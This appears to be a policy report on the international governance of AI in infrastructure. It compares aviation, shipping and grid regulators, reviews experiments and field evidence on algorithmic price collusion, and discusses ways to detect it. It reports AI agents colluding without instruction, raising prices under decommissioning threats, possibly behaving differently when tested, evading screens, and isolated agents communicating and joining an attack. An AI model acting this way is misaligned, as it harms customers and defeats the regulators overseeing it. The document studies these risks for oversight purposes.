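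In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, credits ICAO's common framework with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Better engines, radar and training also made flying safer, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ICAO. ICAO's clearest contribution to coordination is that airliners from any two countries can exchange collision-avoidance messages that both understand.

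### The IMO: flag states and port states

The IMO, the UN shipping agency, has no ship inspectors. Governments negotiate conventions there, and the country that registers a ship, called its flag state, has to enforce them. Some flag states are lax because registration earns them fees. Port states provide a second check. Their inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner repairs a serious defect. Under the main conventions, they apply the same standard to ships from countries that never joined those conventions.

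Port-state control may be the most useful precedent for AI. A port or an electricity market could refuse to connect an AI operator that fails an agreed test, wherever its supplier is based. The supplier's own government would not have to cooperate.

How quickly an IMO rule takes effect depends on the legal route. Governments adopted a convention on ships' ballast water in 2004, but it took effect only in 2017 because enough of them had to ratify it first. Technical amendments to the main safety convention take effect faster because silence counts as consent. An amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted a port security code in December 2002 and brought it into force in July 2004, but the mandatory code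 for autonomous ships will take longer.

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI agents somewhat like ships, which broadcast their identity, position and speed. It suggests building on existing agreements, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty. But crews that smuggle goods or evade sanctions switch their transponders off, which shows a weakness of such tracking.

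### Europe's shared electricity grid

European electricity comes closest to having a supervisor with binding powers. Its *network codes* are EU regulations that govern, for example, how power plants must behave when the grid's frequency drops. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, first writes a guideline. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid companies, then drafts the code, ACER revises it and the European Commission adopts it. A code on cybersecurity took more than two and a half years, from ACER's guideline in July 2021 to adoption in March 2024.

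The codes bind companies directly. They are technically detailed because the grid companies help write them. The drawback is that ENTSO-E's members draft rules for themselves, so ACER reviews the drafts.

Daily coordination is the job of regional coordination centres, such as Coreso in Brussels and TSCNET in Munich. They took up their present role in 2022. A centre's security check works roughly like this:

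1. Each national grid manager sends a model of its own grid for the coming day, with expected generation, consumption and flows.
2. The centre merges the models into one.
3. It simulates the failure of one important line or plant after another and looks for overloads elsewhere.
4. If it finds one, it works out a remedy, such as raising output at a plant in one country and lowering it in another.
5. The grid managers have to carry out this "coordinated action", unless it would push their own grid beyond its safety limits. A grid manager that refuses must explain why, and the centre can then propose something else.

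The centres have real power to give orders, but only for two tasks, calculating how much electricity can cross borders and checking security. National grid managers keep control of the grid in real time. The centres see the planned flows but not the software behind them. If 40 batteries rely on one faulty forecast, the merged model contains 40 plausible schedules and no sign that they share a source.

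Since 2024, ACER has been able to investigate suspicious trading that affects several member states and to inspect company premises. If batteries A and B were in different EU countries and both held back 60 MW, ACER could collect evidence from both, but the national authorities would still decide on any penalty.

### The general AI bodies in December 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of national AI safety institutes. It has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance, which is voluntary, helps outside evaluators choose tests,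 compare results and keep adequate logs.

The network plans to work on AI agents next. SIPRI has suggested it as one possible coordinator of neutral sandboxes, where agents from different developers could interact under observation. SIPRI argues that most safety tests take place inside a single developer's laboratory, and that no framework requires or enables rival developers to test their agents together. Such a sandbox could show whether two freight agents make unauthorised deals. A regulator would learn less about battery software unless the battery companies and their suppliers also took part.

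The UN has created two bodies on AI, but neither can inspect a company or tell it what to do. Its scientific panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI, which first met in Geneva that month, gives governments a place to discuss the evidence. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

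At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he called for openness about serious incidents and near misses. But HeadTopics reports that Gill described the framework as a structure on which countries can build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. It is hard to see what independent overseers could do if a government ignored them.

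The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the main uncertainties are whether the agreement defines an incident and who answers at each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

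The channel could matter for infrastructure if an AI agent were found inside a sensitive system. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that the agent was not part of a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation, but it would not help with coordination that neither government had noticed.

About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a stronger body in October. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The signatories believe voluntary promises like those in the White House accord are not enough. Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was enough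 to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures.

None of these general AI bodies supervises infrastructure, and the bodies that do were not designed to look for coordination between AI operators.

| Body | Information | Standards | Inspection | Binding orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
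| ICAO | Accident reports from states | Yes, with a right to differ | Audits states | Cannot ground airlines |
| IMO | Accident reports from states | Conventions and codes | Audits states; port states inspect ships | None, but port states can detain ships |
| ENTSO-E and regional centres | Daily grid models | ENTSO-E drafts, the Commission adopts | Left to regulators | Two tasks, with a safety exception |
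| Network of AI institutes | Shared research | Voluntary guidance on testing | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific assessments | None | None | None |
| US–China channel | Warnings about incidents | None | None | None |
| *Proposed:* UN risk framework | Incidents and near misses | Common principles | Undefined "oversight" | None |
| *Proposed:* scientists' body | Incident registry | Containment of AI systems | Independent oversight | Not specified |

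### Responses agreed in advance

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes something between a discussion forum and a supervisor with the power to order a stop. Mengesha argues that most AI safety policies are designed to prevent accidents and contain little about how companies and governments should act together after one. As a result, decision-makers may first speak to each other during the crisis.

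Other fields have ways to coordinate in an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear incidents on a common scale so that officials in different countries understand one another immediately. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. In the United States, each infrastructure sector has a designated federal agency that brings its companies together through permanent channels. Mengesha draws three elements from such precedents: advance commitments, compatible procedures, and permanent venues where the same people meet before and during an emergency.

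A public authority would run the proposed *Scenario Response Registry*, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts.

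In the faulty forecast example, each battery company might file the same cautious plan, which is to stop trading if the forecast looks wrong and wait until an engineer has checked it. This is sensible for one battery, but if every company does it, the whole fleet leaves the market at once and causes the shortage that the plans were meant to prevent. An authority that had read every plan could ask the companies to fall back on a preset bid instead. It would have to keep the plans confidential so that A and B could not use them to coordinate.

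Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Mengesha acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file plans they cannot carry out, and everyone might mistake the paperwork for readiness. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. The registry is still a proposal, so its benefits are supported only by argument and by analogy with nuclear accidents and epidemics, which are easier to define than an incident between two bidding programs.

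### Control of infrastructure and its data

Governments have good reasons to refuse a foreign supervisor. A live model of the national grid would show an enemy which lines to attack, and a government that gave up the power to stop or start its plants would still have to answer to voters for a blackout. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

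In 2016 the European Commission proposed regional *operational* centres that could make binding decisions on more tasks. Governments and grid companies resisted, and the 2019 law created the weaker coordination centres instead. EU members already share laws, a grid and decades of experience managing it together. If they would not accept stronger regional centres, a worldwide body with power over generators looks very unlikely.

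Many supporters of international supervision accept that it will be hard to achieve. Mengesha calls binding global coordination unrealistic under present mistrust and recommends starting with national registries, agreements between two countries or pilots in one sector, provided their procedures are compatible enough to join up later. Making market access conditional could persuade others to follow. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Port states enforce shipping rules in a similar way, and the approach works best when a market is too large for suppliers to give up.

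### Faults that rivals do not report

A government may be reluctant to report a fault because doing so admits a weakness. It may also stop communicating for unrelated reasons. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made little use of it afterwards. Governments could stop using an AI channel in the same way, most probably during a dispute in which a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

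Supporters can answer that a supervisor need not rely on self-reporting. After China withheld information about the SARS epidemic in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations so that the WHO could use unofficial reports and ask a state to verify them. The evidence is even better for electricity, because everyone connected to a shared grid can measure its frequency. A country therefore cannot hide the sudden loss of a few thousand megawatts from its neighbours. It could still hide the cause, though, and the frequency would not change if two batteries held back power while a gas plant filled the gap.

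### Slow treaties

The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 but still has no binding treaty on them, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in the negotiations. AI models are changing so quickly that a treaty regulating particular techniques would be out of date before it took effect.

But governments can act quickly after a shock. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force the following month. It required them only to share information, which was easier to agree on than inspections or orders. Supporters of an AI treaty could propose a similarly limited duty and leave the technical rules to annexes, with amendments taking effect unless enough governments object, as at the IMO. Mengesha objects to waiting for a shock because earlier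 regimes were built on lessons from decades of accidents, whereas an AI failure might be too severe and too fast for anyone to learn that way.

### One supervisor, one target

A supervisor that could halt thousands of AI operators would be a valuable target. Someone who stole its credentials could send a false order and cause the kind of blackout that the supervisor's authority was meant to prevent. An attacker with access to its files would also learn which companies depend on the same software.

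A single rule can cause trouble even without an attack, by making many systems act the same way at once. German rules once required small solar installations to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them. By 2011 Germans had installed so many panels that a small rise in frequency could have disconnected far more than the 3,000 MW that Europe's fast reserves can replace, and the government had to order changes to roughly 300,000 installations.

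Supporters reply that these dangers come mainly from concentrating all four powers in one place. One body could collect reports without being connected to the equipment, while national grid managers kept control of it. Orders could go to the infrastructure companies, which would check them before acting, just as grid managers may already refuse an unsafe instruction from a regional centre. But a company that needs ten minutes to verify an order cannot use it against a fault that unfolds in ten seconds, so stopping such faults would still depend on automatic limits in the equipment. A supervisor would be more useful against patterns that last for hours or weeks, such as two bidding programs that have learned to keep prices high, if such patterns exist and somebody can recognise them.

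## Do AI operators coordinate without being told to?

The incentive to coordinate and the temptation to cheat are easiest to see in a hypothetical market with two sellers. Both make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they make. A seller that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns a profit of *q* × (90 − *q* − *r*) dollars, which is highest when *q* = (90 − *r*)/2. If both sellers choose their output this way, each makes 30 units, because 30 is the best response to 30.

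| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Full collusion | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |
| A defects | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | about 1,139 | about 759 |

Under full collusion, the sellers act like a single company and produce 45 units between them. Each earns $112.50 more than when they choose their output independently. But if B keeps its output at 22.5 units, A can earn even more by raising its own to 33.75. B has the same incentive, so if the sellers meet only once, collusion should fail.

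Repeated play changes the calculation. Suppose B responds to any defection by making 30 units in every later round. A then gains about 127 dollars once and loses 112.50 in each round that follows. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, A does better by sticking to 22.5 units when:

1,012.50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,139 + 900δ / (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least about 0.53. In an electricity market that sets a price every five minutes, a dollar in the next round is worth almost as much as a dollar now, so impatience would hardly stop two bidders from colluding. With five sellers, δ must be at least 0.64, because each has more to gain from defecting relative to what it would lose.

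The calculation assumes that B notices the defection, and it shows only that collusion can last once it exists. The theory of repeated games does not predict which outcome a particular learning program will reach, as *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out, so researchers have to find this out by experiment.

Researchers often report their results as a *collusion index*, which compares the sellers' average profit π with the two benchmarks:

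Δ = (π − 900) / (1,012.50 − 900)

The index is 0 when sellers choose independently and 1 under full collusion. If each seller made 25 units, the price would be 50 dollars, each would earn 1,000 dollars, and the index would be 0.89. Some researchers use an index based on prices, which is not directly comparable. It would be only 0.67 here, because the price would have risen two-thirds of the way from 40 to 55 dollars. Neither index shows why profits are high, since programs that have not yet learned to compete can also score well above zero.

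### Learning programs in pricing games

The early experiments used reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of what each price earns, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result held up when costs, demand and the number of firms varied.

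Other learning programs behave differently. Bichler and colleagues put seven common types into a market with two sellers, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. They tested all 28 possible pairs for ten million rounds each, and 25 pairs ended at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a pair of UCB programs, which favour prices they have not tried often. They kept the price at 0.93 on a scale from 0, the cost of production, to 1, the highest price allowed.

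Pricing programs that learn slowly can leave customers paying too much for years without any coordination. Pairs that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle at competitive prices, which would be almost six years in an electricity market with 288 rounds a day. Pairs that could also see the rival's price and work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, or about five weeks.

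An infrastructure company would probably not let a program experiment on a live market for that long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 study, notes that Q-learning needs extensive exploration to reach collusion, which costs the firm money. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, reached cooperative prices in some runs but not others. A supplier could train such a program in a simulator before selling it, and the simulated rivals might then influence whether it colludes.

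### Language-model agents

A language model's training data include textbook accounts of competition and cartels, so the model may recognise the situation within a few rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also kept prices above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report that the agents may have reached such prices faster than reinforcement-learning programs, and that rewording the instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

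Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would divide a market between themselves. They designed the two-product market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later used to test automatic penalties. Lin and colleagues paired each of six commercial models with an identical copy for 50 rounds, without telling the agents how long the game would last. The agents could see the previous 15 rounds and leave notes for themselves, but could not message each other.

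In a GPT-4.1 run that the researchers call representative, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Customers got about 73 percent of the benefit they would have had under competition, compared with about 67 percent under full collusion. Firms did not return to products they had given up, even though returning would have raised their short-run profit.

Some specialisation is efficient in this market because each firm makes one product more cheaply than its rival. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the cost difference was one dollar instead of ten. Many of the six models divided the market, though only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

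Collusion was much weaker in a busier market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated an auction with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. Each unit was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at 90. Sellers who could message one another asked for more than 90 on average, and their asking prices drew closer together over the 30 rounds. Sellers who could not message one another did not ask for more than 90 after the first ten rounds.

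Sellers who could exchange messages asked for more, but their average sale price was 90.52 dollars, compared with 87.71 without messages, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They also made less total profit over the session because they sold fewer units. Pressure from the chief executive had a stronger effect: when a message threatened to decommission agents with poor profit margins, the average price rose to 96.26 dollars. Warning agents that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licences lowered the price to 86.24 dollars, but when agents received both the threat and the warning, it was 96.16. So a company can encourage collusion by setting aggressive profit targets, even if it never asks agents to collude.

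### How fragile the collusion is

Most early experiments paired an agent with a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents, using versions of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" ones to consider only the near future. The agents had data on their own prices, sales and profits but no information about how demand worked.

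| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

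Differences in patience or data between sellers weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A language-model agent and a Q-learning program never reached sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds. Adding a third seller did not simply weaken collusion, since three sellers took longer to coordinate than two but reached a higher price.

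Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of language model can collude or compete depending on how a company sets it up. In one version, the agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high, even when the cheaper seller took every customer. In another version, the agent received a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and set the probabilities that a program used to draw its prices. Two of those agents moved towards the competitive price.

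The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran each variation five times. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary had the largest effects. Making the agent issue probabilities instead of a single price changed little by itself. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size. The results suggest that an auditor who checks only an agent's instructions and model could miss what determines its conduct.

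A fast competitor could also bring high prices down. When Bichler and colleagues paired the first kind of agent with a learning program that could observe the agent's price, the program priced just below the agent and earned 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to around 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Judging by these experiments, two similar language-model agents are quite likely to collude spontaneously when each can follow the other's prices. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, reached a similar result in 2026 at Brazil's competition authority. Without instructions to collude, their two agents settled above the competitive price of 6, in a market where the cartel price was 8. The evidence is much less worrying for five sellers, or for sellers using different kinds of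 software.

### A simulated electricity grid

Most of these markets leave out power lines and limits on generator capacity. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) includes both in a simulation of a small grid. The grid's four generators could produce 157 MW in total, while customers needed between 66 and 96 MW and did not use less when the price rose. A reinforcement-learning program set each generator's bids. It had access to that generator's output and profit and to the price at every point on the grid, but not to rivals' bids.

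The researchers trained the programs for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 scenarios, which varied in demand, generating costs, and whether the power lines had limits. When the lines had spare capacity, prices were only modestly higher than if every generator had bid at cost. When the limits were tight, prices were much higher. High prices alone do not indicate collusion, since a generator can raise its price when congestion keeps its rivals' power from reaching its customers.

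To separate collusion from this local market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the three scenarios that looked most informative and ran three tests:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to chase the highest immediate profit. In two scenarios rivals responded by lowering their bids, which cut the defector's profit, and later returned to their old bids.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the programs with almost no memory and little interest in future profit. Bids did not fall consistently, but the punishment disappeared.
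- **A return to competition.** They let each generator in turn choose its most profitable immediate response. In the same two scenarios the first to move gained at the start, but profits then generally fell below their original level.

The remaining scenario failed all three tests, although its prices were also high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to market power. In the two suspicious scenarios, prices stayed high after the programs lost their ability to punish, so part of the high price there also came from the congested lines.

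This experiment is the closest to the example of batteries A and B, and it supports a real but limited concern. The researchers adapted a test grid that had been designed for an earlier study to allow strong collusion, then examined the most suspicious cases. Demand never changed, which makes a rival's defection easier to recognise than it would be on a windy evening. During training, the part of each program that evaluated its decisions could also use joint information about the market. Rival companies would not normally train their programs this way, although a supplier that built bidding software for several of them could.

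The bidders were reinforcement-learning programs. There seems to be no comparable published experiment with language-model agents on a simulated grid. RAND's grid simulation did not include a market price that its players could raise.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence is scarcer because companies rarely announce when they start using pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred when German petrol stations adopted it by looking for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They found many such changes around the time the software is thought to have become widespread.

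Stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not. A station might adopt it because business is already improving, and a simple comparison would then attribute the higher profit to the software. To reduce this problem, the study used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

In their working paper, adopting the software raised stations' margins by 9 percent, but only where a station had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. If the software had only helped stations forecast demand or manage costs, single adopters and stations without rivals should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests softer competition between the programs.

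High prices at German fuel stations do not establish that the stations' pricing programs taught themselves to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that many of the stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two programs from the same supplier might keep prices high because they learned to respond to each other, because they shared a design that avoids price cuts, or because the supplier took both customers' interests into account.

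Petrol stations resemble sellers in a local electricity market in that they sell a nearly identical product, can watch one another's prices, and compete every day. But a driver can go to a cheaper station, whereas an electricity auction normally sets one price for everyone, so a battery operator that holds back power raises its rivals' income too.

### Real battery bids in Australia

Power companies can withhold output without AI. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, a 2025 study, examines a suspected 2016 case in Italy's Brindisi region. To attribute high prices to software, a researcher therefore needs to find something in the bids that the owners' interests do not explain.

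Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied real bids in Australia's National Electricity Market. He collected data on 52 large batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used public sources to identify the bidding software of 42. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic controlled about two-thirds of the combined capacity of those 42 batteries.

Batteries with the same software often changed their bids at the same time. This became more common after July 2025, when the market operator began to publish more data on how much energy batteries held. Among batteries in the same region, the average correlation in the timing of rebids rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for those with the same software and stayed at around 0.04 for those with different software. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission had warned a year earlier that detailed market data could help bidding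 programs coordinate. So far, though, the evidence shows only correlated behaviour. The new data also helped batteries save their energy for times of scarcity, and programs that share a forecast will move together even if each serves only its owner.

Eschenbaum's main test is stricter. He took power that a battery had offered at too high a price to sell, lowered its price to the market-clearing price, and recalculated the result. He also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth later in the evening, since there may be a good reason to wait before selling it.

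Suppose that selling another 10 MW would earn a battery's owner 200 dollars, after allowing for the lost chance to sell later. The extra supply would also lower the market price, costing another company whose battery uses the same software 300 dollars. Software that served only the first owner would sell, so if it held back, it would be acting as if the other company's profit counted at least two-thirds as much as the first owner's (200 divided by 300).

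Eschenbaum estimates that this weight is close to one in the evening peak, as if one company owned all the batteries. He found the effect only where one supplier's software controlled roughly 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Above 70 percent, one owner usually dominated, so there were too few separate companies for a reliable test.

He also compared the results with 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different software but were similar to the real groups in number and capacity. None explained the withheld power as well as the real groups did. The effect was concentrated in bids that the software changed within 15 minutes of delivery. Forecasts are accurate by then, so a forecasting mistake is a less likely explanation.

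This is the strongest evidence so far that unsanctioned coordination may already occur in infrastructure. Such coordination would also conflict with the Australian Energy Regulator's expectation that bids made through a supplier reflect each company's own interests. However, the evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, and other researchers have yet to confirm it. The test infers the programs' goals from their behavior, so it can't establish how they came to act this way. It also depends on knowing who profits from each battery, because an energy company can rent the output of a battery that another company owns. If one trader controlled both batteries, that would be enough to explain the restraint. Fluence says its customers vet the software carefully before choosing it.

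The estimated harm is modest, about 5.5 million dollars a year. Eschenbaum calculated it by changing one battery's bid at a time while keeping the others fixed. He also excluded six days of extreme prices, so the figure omits some of the evenings when withheld power could have cost customers the most.

Batteries have lowered prices far more than this conduct could have raised them. Newsbase reports that Australian evening peak prices fell to around 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, less than a quarter of their level a year earlier, as batteries undercut gas plants. Eschenbaum's finding could still be right, because prices can fall sharply and remain higher than they would be under full competition. But a regulator that discouraged bidding software to prevent a small overcharge could easily cost customers more than it saved them.

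### From test markets to infrastructure

The experiments suggest that collusion becomes much harder with five sellers, and a national electricity market has many more. But the relevant number is how many sellers can supply the next megawatt at a given place and time, which might be two or three on a hot evening with a congested power line. Eschenbaum's 30 percent threshold also implies that a regulator should count software suppliers as well as owners. The two-seller experiments are therefore relevant to particular hours and regions, but applying them to the whole market would greatly overstate the risk.

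**Physical limits.** A 100 MW battery can't win the whole market by bidding low, as a defector can in pricing games where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The two-seller market from the start of this section shows how such limits can work against collusion. If neither seller could make more than 25 units, each would earn 1,000 dollars under competition and only 12.50 dollars more by colluding. A seller could also do little to punish a defector, so collusion would require a δ of at least 0.8 instead of 0.53. A battery that runs empty after two hours is in a similar position. But limits on power lines have the opposite effect because they shut out competitors, as the simulated grid showed.

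A price cap of 45 dollars in the two-seller market would reduce each seller's gain from collusion from 112.50 to 62.50 dollars. Electricity price caps are usually much higher, because high prices are supposed to attract supply during shortages. The simulated grid had a cap of 4,000 euros per megawatt-hour. The conduct that Eschenbaum describes typically changed the price by 1.28 dollars, which no practical cap would prevent. A cap may even help sellers coordinate by giving them an obvious price to aim for. In some of the games run by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent periodically returned to the highest permitted price, apparently to get its rival to raise its price too.

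In the auction experiment, the threat of losing a licence lowered prices on its own but made almost no difference once the chief executive demanded higher margins. A similar threat might make an infrastructure company monitor its software more carefully, but it would not affect a program that has no information about it. Licensing and long construction times also keep out new competitors who could undercut a collusive price. High prices may therefore last longer in electricity than in the retail markets that many pricing experiments imitate, since online shops face new rivals every week.

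The evidence for aviation and freight is almost entirely indirect. The pricing experiments apply best to fares and freight rates, which companies have begun to let AI set. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. Freight agents that negotiate in ordinary language may be at greater risk than programs that only post prices, since messages made collusion easier in the auction experiment. But none of these studies tested how rival companies' programs reserve airspace, book berths or assign trucks.

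AI agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These agents all came from one developer, so they are weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would behave.

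## Can unsanctioned coordination be detected, attributed and punished?

Eschenbaum tried to infer the objectives of Australian bidding programs with access only to public records. A regulator can go further by screening bids for suspicious patterns, demanding a program and rerunning it against simulated rivals, or changing the market data that bidders receive and observing how they respond.

### Screening prices and output

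A screen is a statistical filter that picks out cases for an inspector to examine. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, report that electricity regulators routinely look for unusually close prices, sudden breaks in bidding patterns, and companies that withhold capacity at the same time. For batteries A and B, a screen might compare their offers on hot evenings with those on similar evenings a year earlier, and flag the pair if both had fallen.

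Screens cost regulators little to run because they already have the bids. They have worked well on public tenders, even when only some of the bidders colluded. But researchers built those screens from known cartel cases, and nobody has a comparable collection of cases involving AI operators. A screen also needs a baseline of normal competition, which may not exist for a new battery with new software.

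A screen for coordination can flag uncoordinated programs just because they use the same forecast. Programs that do coordinate may learn to evade the screen by adding random variation to their bids or taking turns holding back.

### Rerunning a program

To replay an evening, an investigator needs the exact version of A's program, its settings, the data it read and a simulator of the market. The investigator first checks that the program reproduces its real bids, then raises B's offer from 40 MW to 100 MW and watches how A's program responds. If it offers far more power for a while and then returns to 40 MW, it appears to be punishing B. If its bids do not change, a shared forecast is the more likely explanation.

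The result is only as good as the simulated rivals, and a program may behave differently if it can recognise a test. Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing at random as well as after a flag, so that agents cannot learn to predict audits.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that applies a statistical test to the data one seller's program collects, without a simulator or data from rivals. The test is based on *regret*, the extra profit the seller could have made by choosing differently if its rivals' choices had stayed the same. Regret is low for a program that competes well but higher for one that colludes, because the colluding program keeps passing up the profit it could make by undercutting its rival.

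In the two-seller market from the previous section, a colluding seller that makes 22.5 units has a regret of about 127 dollars a round, which is what it would gain by defecting. When both sellers make 30 units, neither has any regret.

This calculation depends on the seller's costs. The true cost is 10 dollars a unit, but suppose the seller claims 32.50 and the regulator cannot disprove it. At that cost, 22.5 units is the best response to a rival's 22.5, so the regret disappears. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) also finds in experiments that a regulator that knows very little about a seller's costs may be unable to detect its high prices. Costs are particularly hard to verify for batteries, because the main cost of selling at seven o'clock is losing the chance to sell at nine, and that depends on the price the owner expected at nine.

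The audit can also miss coordination that requires no short-term sacrifice. When A and B each offer 40 MW, A could earn more by offering almost 50 MW, because the gas plant would still be needed and the price would not fall. A's regret is therefore above zero. But if both offer just under 45 MW, neither can earn more by changing its own offer. Both would pass the audit, and customers would still pay 400 dollars instead of 100.

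### Changing what bidders can see

A market operator could delay the release of rivals' data on randomly chosen days. Programs that respond to each other's bids should behave differently on those days, while programs that only share a forecast should keep moving together.

Australia's release of more battery data in July 2025 was an accidental version of this experiment, but it affected every bidder at once. Randomly delaying the data would give a cleaner comparison, but would make planning somewhat harder for honest bidders who need it.

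A program could get around the delay by inferring its rival's output from the market price. A supplier that runs both programs could pass the information between them on its own servers. A program that has already settled on high bids may keep making them for weeks, so a short experiment could wrongly clear it.

### 590 flags

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when coordination is rare. Suppose a regulator screens all 10,000 pairs of AI operators in a market with about 142 operators, and 1 percent of the pairs coordinate. If the screen catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it flags 95 pairs that coordinate and 495 that don't.

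| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that coordinate | 95 | 5 | 100 |
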